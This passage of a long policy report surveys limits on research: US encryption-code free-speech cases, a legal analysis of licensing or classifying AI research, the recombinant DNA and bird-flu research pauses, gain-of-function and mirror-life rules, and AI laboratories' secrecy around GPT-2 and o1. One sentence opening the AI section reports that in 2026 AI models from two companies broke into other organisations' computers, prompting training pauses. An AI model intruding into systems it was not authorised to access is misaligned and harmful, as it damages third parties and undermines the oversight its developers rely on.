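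On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her judgment by two votes to one, for narrower reasons. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint. Such a system can be lawful if it has strict safeguards, but this one let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought national security or foreign policy required it. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and refused applicants could not challenge the decision in court.

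Fletcher stressed that the panel was not holding that all software is expressive. It gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The government had also not argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in direct and immediate danger, so the panel did not have to consider that claim. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought that exporting encryption code is more like conduct than speech, because most people want the code for what it does and could not read it. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

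The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, in a short order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the first panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the lawsuit, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed its rules and the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in July 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein no longer had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. Neither the withdrawn opinion nor Patel's earlier rulings bind any court, although lawyers still cite the reasoning.

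### Junger and the ghost-gun files

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it included controlled software. The trial judge ruled for the government, holding that encryption code is mainly functional and that the First Amendment doesn't protect it.

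Three Sixth Circuit judges unanimously reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). They held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They did not strike down the export rules. They reasoned that what code can do matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them. The evidence did not settle this, and the rules had just changed, so the judges sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules. *Junger* established that source code has some First Amendment protection in the four states the court covers, but not how much.

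A dispute over untraceable "ghost guns" has since made the law less certain. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files for 3D-printing firearms (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, challenged the law, and in February the Third Circuit (2026) ruled against the company. The judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not supplied enough facts to show that its own code was expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code needs such extra evidence, and claimed that the appeals courts now disagree. An AI researcher who published readable training code with an explanation would have a better case than a company that posted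 files only for machines.

### Could US law restrict AI research?

The fullest attempt to apply this history to AI is *Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of MIRI. It compares two policies. Under approval regulation, a company would need a licence to train a powerful model, release its weights (the trained values of its parameters) or sell access to it. Under research classification, the government would decide which AI findings are secret, as it does with nuclear data. In their legal analysis, Mark and Scher find approval regulation much easier to defend.

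#### Free speech

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think weights probably have no protection, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea to another person. That is plausible, but they support it by saying that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in Bernstein, a question the court expressly left open. They also write that the government withdrew the case, but it was the court that withdrew its own opinion. Their conclusion about weights therefore relies on an analogy that no appeals court in the two encryption cases endorsed.

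Classifying research would be the plainest form of prior restraint. To stop a publication, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". This test comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher doubt that a forecast about superintelligence would meet it. They point out that the government could prove what a hydrogen bomb does when it won its injunction against *The Progressive*, but that as of September 2025 nothing comparable had been demonstrated for AI. They recommend avoiding blanket research bans and classifying only findings that meet the test.

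Judges would review a licence for releasing models less strictly if it came with clear criteria, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The encryption rules in Bernstein lacked most of these safeguards. The standard would also depend on what the safety tests measured. The government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule if a court thought the tests targeted what a model says, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. An important interest and a rule closely related to it would be enough if the court thought they targeted what a model does.

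Mark and Scher think the government could meet even the stricter standard, based on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect a judge to find the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control over AI. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to particular groups, and the Court said it was not approving limits on independent speech. Someone who publishes a model or a paper for the whole world is closer to an independent speaker than to a terrorist group's instructor.

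#### Authority from Congress

No federal agency now has the power to adopt either policy. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to show clear permission from Congress before they decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Judges gave the EPA far more latitude in 1976, when they let it limit lead in gasoline. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would almost certainly consider AI licensing a major question. President Biden used the Defense Production Act for his 2023 order on AI, but Mark and Scher don't think the Act would be enough, because Congress passed it to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

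Even with permission, an agency might be too slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and a second review can take another 90. These steps can add up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. A standard questionnaire for AI companies needs separate approval, which takes almost nine months by the steps Mark and Scher list. They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures. This would help the agency keep up with new models, but if it changes its criteria every few months, it may have trouble showing that the criteria are clear, as the free-speech cases require.

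#### Due process

The Constitution's guarantee of due process would be a smaller obstacle. Americans have no fundamental right to develop a technology, but the government cannot take away a licence a company already holds without fair procedure. Courts would usually expect a hearing first, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 for a suspended driver's licence. In an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, as courts have allowed when officials seize spoiled food. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless renewed, so that no company can expect to keep one forever. They do not address whether the government would have to compensate a company that had spent heavily on a model it could not release.

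#### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a template for classification because it covers private and university research and includes a procedure for releasing data that is no longer dangerous. The Act is a stronger model administratively than constitutionally, because the *Progressive* case left the born-secret rule unsettled. The government also rarely prosecutes people for revealing nuclear data, partly because a trial could expose more of it. Mark and Scher admit that enforcement would be harder for AI. They cite Jack Teixeira, an airman who shared secret military documents in an online chat group in 2023, and note that someone who received a secret AI method might be able to use it on a personal computer.

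Most of this analysis concerns publishing research or releasing models. A limit on the experiments themselves might be much easier to defend than a rule against writing down new training methods, because running thousands of chips for months looks more like conduct than speech.

### Other countries

These obstacles are specific to American law. Germany's constitution explicitly protects scientific research, so a ban there would face a challenge even if a court did not consider code to be speech. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 forbids ministers to use export controls against ordinary scientific communication or publication unless the restriction is necessary. France went further than the United States for much of the 1990s and required permission to use strong encryption even within the country. It relaxed the rule in 1999, when online businesses had come to need strong encryption.

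## Genetic engineering and flu research: scientists who paused or withheld their work

Several limits on biology research began with the scientists themselves or the agencies that funded them, whereas American officials tried to impose secrecy on cryptographers, most of whom did not want it. Biologists have twice agreed to stop some of their own experiments for months, and a group of them now asks that nobody ever build one kind of organism. These cases are good evidence that researchers will sometimes give up work voluntarily, but the pauses were short and most research in each field continued.

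### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 biologists could put a gene from one species into a bacterium, which then copied the gene each time it divided. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, and nobody knew how likely that was.

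In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten other scientists published a letter on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Berg had already put off such an experiment after colleagues objected. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the response to the new technology remarkably swift. Western laboratories seem to have kept to the pause.

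About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
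|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
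| High | Work that could make an organism much more harmful | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered exhaust air |

Participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous germs. They wanted the precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as researchers learned more. Their most useful idea was to rely on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less.

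The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that took its money for this work had to follow them and set up biosafety committees, which the Future of Privacy Forum later took as a model for AI. Companies complied voluntarily. Researchers at Fort Detrick in Maryland then tested the danger directly by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

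The original pause lasted about seven months and caused little disruption. Some later rules caused more. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was racing to clone the human insulin gene and had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined the attempt. The company Genentech won the race by assembling the gene chemically, which let it avoid the strictest requirements. Human insulin from bacteria still went on sale in 1982, so the rules are unlikely to have delayed it by many years.

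The organisers of Asilomar had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but by 1974 it was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme inside nominally civilian institutes. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the weapons work only in 1992. An agreement among scientists could not have stopped a secret government programme, and neither could the convention, because it had no inspections. This supports the old objection that restraint without verification works only on people who are willing to comply.

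NIH now plans to replace the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period closed on 19 October.

People who want an "Asilomar for AI" can point out that biologists acted before anyone was hurt. The biologists could test the danger in a sealed room, however, and they loosened the rules when the results were reassuring. AI researchers can test many dangers in small models, but people who fear superintelligence think the test that would settle the question could itself cause a catastrophe.

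### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu experiments. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers said their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that somebody would use the papers to make a weapon.

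NIH had helped pay for both projects, but nobody had stopped either before the papers reached *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. Officials never built such a system, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law.

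Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, mostly flu specialists, favoured full publication. On 30 March the advisory board reversed its position after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by twelve to six to publish Fouchier's main results. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export, much as the State Department had treated encryption code. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

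The board's first request came too late to work well. Two laboratories already had the results, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and reviewers had copies of the manuscripts. By then, restricting the papers could at best have delayed the spread of the methods. A funder that examined the proposals could have asked whether the experiments were worth doing. From March 2012, a new US policy required agencies to look for such risks in the projects they funded.

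The researchers had more success pausing the experiments. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. They extended the pause, then ended it in January 2013 for countries that had settled their safety rules. The signatories included most of the leading researchers in a small field, and they expected to resume. Stopping for a year while governments write rules is much easier than abandoning a line of work for good.

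### The unilateralist's curse

Decisions to withhold research can also fail because one group can publish what all the others have withheld. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations in which several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group as a whole. The agent that acts will tend to be the one that most underestimates the harm.

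Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. For one laboratory it is 10 percent, and for twenty it is about 88 percent. Nobody in this example is reckless or selfish. The calculation does depend on independence. If all ten consult the same advisers and make the same mistakes, the figure falls towards 10 percent.

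Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks. One way to apply it is a vote. If the ten laboratories publish only when at least six agree, the chance of a wrong release falls to about 0.015 percent. But if any laboratory can veto publication, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking a safe result dangerous, there is a 65 percent chance that useful work will be blocked.

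The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often done good, and it quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that history does not clearly support their principle. Clair Patterson's research on lead is a fair example, since the specialists of 1965 might well have voted against him.

Another essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, examines agents who learn from what others do. A laboratory that knows nine others have the same result and kept quiet can take their silence as a warning. This helps only if the laboratory knows about the others and trusts them to stay silent, a trust that Joliot's team in Paris lacked in 1939.

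Schubert (2022) lists a possible case from biology that Gregory Lewis described in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and argued that the work could lead to a better vaccine. Critics thought it would make smallpox easier to recreate. Two journals rejected the paper before a third published it in January 2018. The third journal's editors may have been right about the benefits, but the first two journals' rejections did not keep the work from becoming public.

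### Withholding the money

Governments can avoid some of these problems by refusing to pay for the experiments. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, but the dispute is about work that could make a germ more deadly or contagious. In 2014, a laboratory mistake may have exposed workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

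The funding pause halted 21 projects at first, and NIH later let ten of them continue. Officials asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause did not apply to laboratories that used only private or foreign money. It ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a special review for research that could create a germ capable of causing a pandemic.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and asked for a stricter policy within 120 days. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics consider tuberculosis a strange target, since it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

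The U.S. Government issued the new rules more than ten months late, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. They bar federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. Applicants must state in writing whether their work meets this description, and an independent body reviews doubtful cases, normally within 90 days. The same body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations stating that a project raises no concern. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

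NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. However, the policy prohibits funding, so a laboratory with no federal money can still do the experiments. Universities that take federal money must report such work to their funding agency even when somebody else pays for it. According to a November summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026), a working group will explore rules for privately funded research.

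The drafters replaced lists of germs with a general definition based on risk. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that he welcomes the change because no list can anticipate everything biologists might create. He says the rules would exclude experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But a general definition also creates uncertainty about enforcement. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who wants strict controls, told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that the broad definitions could stop research the country needs for future outbreaks.

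Anyone writing restrictions on AI research would face the same choice. A list of forbidden training methods would soon be out of date, while a ban on anything that might lead to dangerous AI would leave researchers unsure what was allowed. Biologists have the advantage of knowing many of the traits that make a germ dangerous.

The policy also does not cover most purely computational biology, including software that designs new organisms. It applies once a researcher plans to make the organism, so the drafters still treat the laboratory as where the danger begins. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance on oversight, and research institutions have until January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review body are in place.

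### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it.

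In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that researchers should not create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes the 299-page technical report that came with the warning. The group included people who work on mirror-image molecules, and several had once hoped to build a mirror organism. They estimated that nobody would be able to build one for at least a decade. They did not object to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

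The danger is still a prediction. A mirror bacterium would find less usable food and might struggle to infect cells whose molecules do not fit its own. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government science advisers stressed this uncertainty, while the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic. The research organisation RAND published a strategy in July to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it.

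The main official response so far is a footnote in the July 2026 US policy, which adds mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund. No government has passed a law against making them, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagree about whether a ban now would be premature. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing mirror life is harder than the wide agreement about its dangers suggests. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be valuable for producing drugs but would also be a large step towards a complete mirror organism.

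In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Even if the method works, finding a mirror organism is a different task from finding a laboratory that is trying to build one.

The effort to prevent mirror life is the closest parallel in biology to the campaign against superintelligence, since both aim to stop work before any example exists. Mirror life is easier to give up than superintelligence because no company depends on selling it, and researchers can pursue many of the benefits without making anything that reproduces. The agreement has not faced a serious test, because no one has yet had to abandon a nearly finished mirror bacterium.

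### Why biologists could hold back

The small size of these fields helped. Many of the leading researchers in recombinant DNA could meet in one conference centre, and 39 signatures were enough for the flu moratorium. People who know one another can agree quickly and are likely to hear about a breach. Researchers who broke the agreement also risked losing the respect of the colleagues who reviewed their papers and grant applications.

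Public funding made the agreements enforceable. NIH could require containment without a new criminal law because universities wanted its grants. It had less power over companies, but there was little industry to resist Asilomar when it took place. Berg and colleagues noted that nobody had yet put the new techniques to practical use, and Genentech wasn't founded until 1976. The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government could not stop their research by withholding grants. Some have delayed releasing a model but kept developing it, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the research.

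Dangerous biology also requires trained people, physical materials and, for the riskiest work, laboratories with expensive safety equipment. Officials can inspect the laboratories and control some supplies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* for November 2026 includes a *Science* article on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA. This protection is incomplete because a careless or hostile group can work without the safety equipment.

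Finally, most scientists could continue their careers. Asilomar let most genetic engineering proceed, the flu moratorium exempted other flu research, and chemists may still make mirror molecules. Scientists gave up less because the restraint applied only to particular experiments. A comparable AI agreement would have to leave most researchers with useful work and include a way to tell that work from research that makes AI more capable in general. The transformer was originally developed for translation, which suggests that this is harder than telling a mirror protein from a living mirror cell.

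## What AI laboratories withhold and what AI law restricts today

AI companies now keep many of their best methods secret, mainly to stay ahead of competitors. The main AI laws regulate the release of powerful models and the export of chips, but barely restrict research or publication. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training after their models broke into other organisations' computers, and those pauses came closer to a research restriction than anything in the laws.

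### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text and could continue an opening sentence coherently for a page or more. According to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a technical paper and a version with less than a tenth of the parameters, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

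This broke with a norm of openness that CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, described as prevailing in machine learning. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* reports that some critics suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the model's power for publicity.

OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the risks. The design was already public, because GPT-2 was a larger version of an earlier model, so OpenAI mainly withheld a model and only partly withheld research. OpenAI also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, since the same innovations are central to the rest of the field. Opponents of research restrictions can cite this as a reason not to try, but people who want to slow all of AI can agree with it too.

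OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Nobody had yet released a copy of the full model. The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had held back their largest models.

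Later that month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy. They had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the code of Grover, the Allen Institute team's model, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard tests.

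The students argued that withholding their copy would protect nobody because so many others could make one. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Their release fits the pattern of the unilateralist's curse. People kept using the students' version of the training data, downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

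OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that people surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone. However, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated people could copy a language model without any release.

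The nine-month delay probably had little effect, good or bad. GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, so the episode is weak evidence about how a staged release would work for a dangerous model. But if GPT-2 had been capable of a catastrophe, the delay would have gained OpenAI about six months before two students with donated computing time made the full model available.

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become far cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. The original training used 32 Google chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests, in about three hours for about $73. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Withholding a model therefore delays its reproduction for only a limited time, even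 if nobody leaks anything.

### Why laboratories keep their methods secret

MIRI had adopted a more sweeping policy three months before GPT-2. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI studied alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend, and worried that a good theory of it might also help people build more capable AI.

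MIRI illustrated the problem with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible rounding error in a calculation. It doesn't make computers faster, so a result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble.

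MIRI also had reasons for secrecy that were unrelated to danger. Its researchers found that they could think more freely in closed meetings, that explaining half-finished ideas took time, and that few outsiders had found the earlier papers useful. MIRI admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems. Because MIRI had no product to protect, its policy is the clearest case of a laboratory keeping secrets for safety. It is hard to say whether the policy prevented any harm. MIRI reported in December 2020 that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, so there may have been little worth hiding.

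Commercial motives are much easier to find at the large companies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. It also reported that OpenAI had accurately predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less, which is useful to a competitor deciding whether to pay for a large training run.

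A month later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, indicated that competition mattered more than safety. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that the field was in a "competitive phase" and that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason for keeping them closed. He expected safety to become the obvious reason later. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 announcement, which he co-wrote and which gave safety as the reason for withholding a much weaker model.

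Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also reportedly withheld research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish papers. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, had to wait six months before publication. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research.

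DeepMind had reportedly also held back studies in which Google's models performed worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A laboratory that kept secrets only for safety would normally want people to know about such weaknesses, at least once someone had fixed them.

The motive for secrecy matters because a company that keeps a method secret for profit still uses it to train new models and sell access to them. Secrecy slows imitators but not the company that made the discovery, which is often the one closest to building something dangerous.

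Secrecy may also drive researchers away. DeepMind's share of hires for research and advanced engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed, but current and former staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year, 60 percent took their knowledge to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

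### How quickly competitors copied o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts so that the model produces more like them. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

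OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, giving "competitive advantage" as one reason. The programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on o1's reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision (*Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Even so, the announcement revealed that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to reason. It also included some complete examples of the model's reasoning.

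*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) described an attempt to replicate o1 that academics in China, the United States and Abu Dhabi began the same day. In November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) presented a shortcut called distillation, in which the team trained an existing model on tens of thousands of outputs collected from o1. Their model scored higher on the AIME than o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released. The report warned that a distilled model is limited by the abilities of the model it learns from.

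The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), four months after o1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains how DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek first trained a trial version without any human-written examples of reasoning. A program checked whether the answer was correct, or whether the code ran, and whether the output had the right format. The trial version reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1.

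Others spent very little. *s1* (2025), a paper on a simple way to build such models, cites Sky-T1, whose makers claimed to match o1-preview on a budget of $450. The $450 covered only extra training for a model that another company had already built and released for free.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares AI advances to the four-minute mile because once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into doing it too. For example, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

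Knowing that the method worked probably helped o1's imitators decide which experiments to fund. But some were already close. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenth of a competitor's compute. The imitator still has to run a new training process, which might take three months while the leader moves ahead, and the leader can copy ideas in return. Distillation may reduce the disadvantage several-fold, but only if the leading company lets others use its model.

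A publication restriction that still allowed product launches would therefore protect the details of a method for some months, but the launch would reveal that the method works, which is the most useful thing to know about it. The injunction against *The Progressive* had the same defect. To hide that a method works, a company would also have to keep the model private and give up the revenue.

### What the law covers

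The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of the AI laws. Article 2 exempts models built solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 5 prohibits practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour, regardless of the system's architecture. Companies that sell general-purpose models must document how the models work, including their architecture, and show regulators the documents on request, but they are also free to publish this information.

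The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. A thousand chips each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. These duties do not prevent anyone from training a larger model or using a new design.

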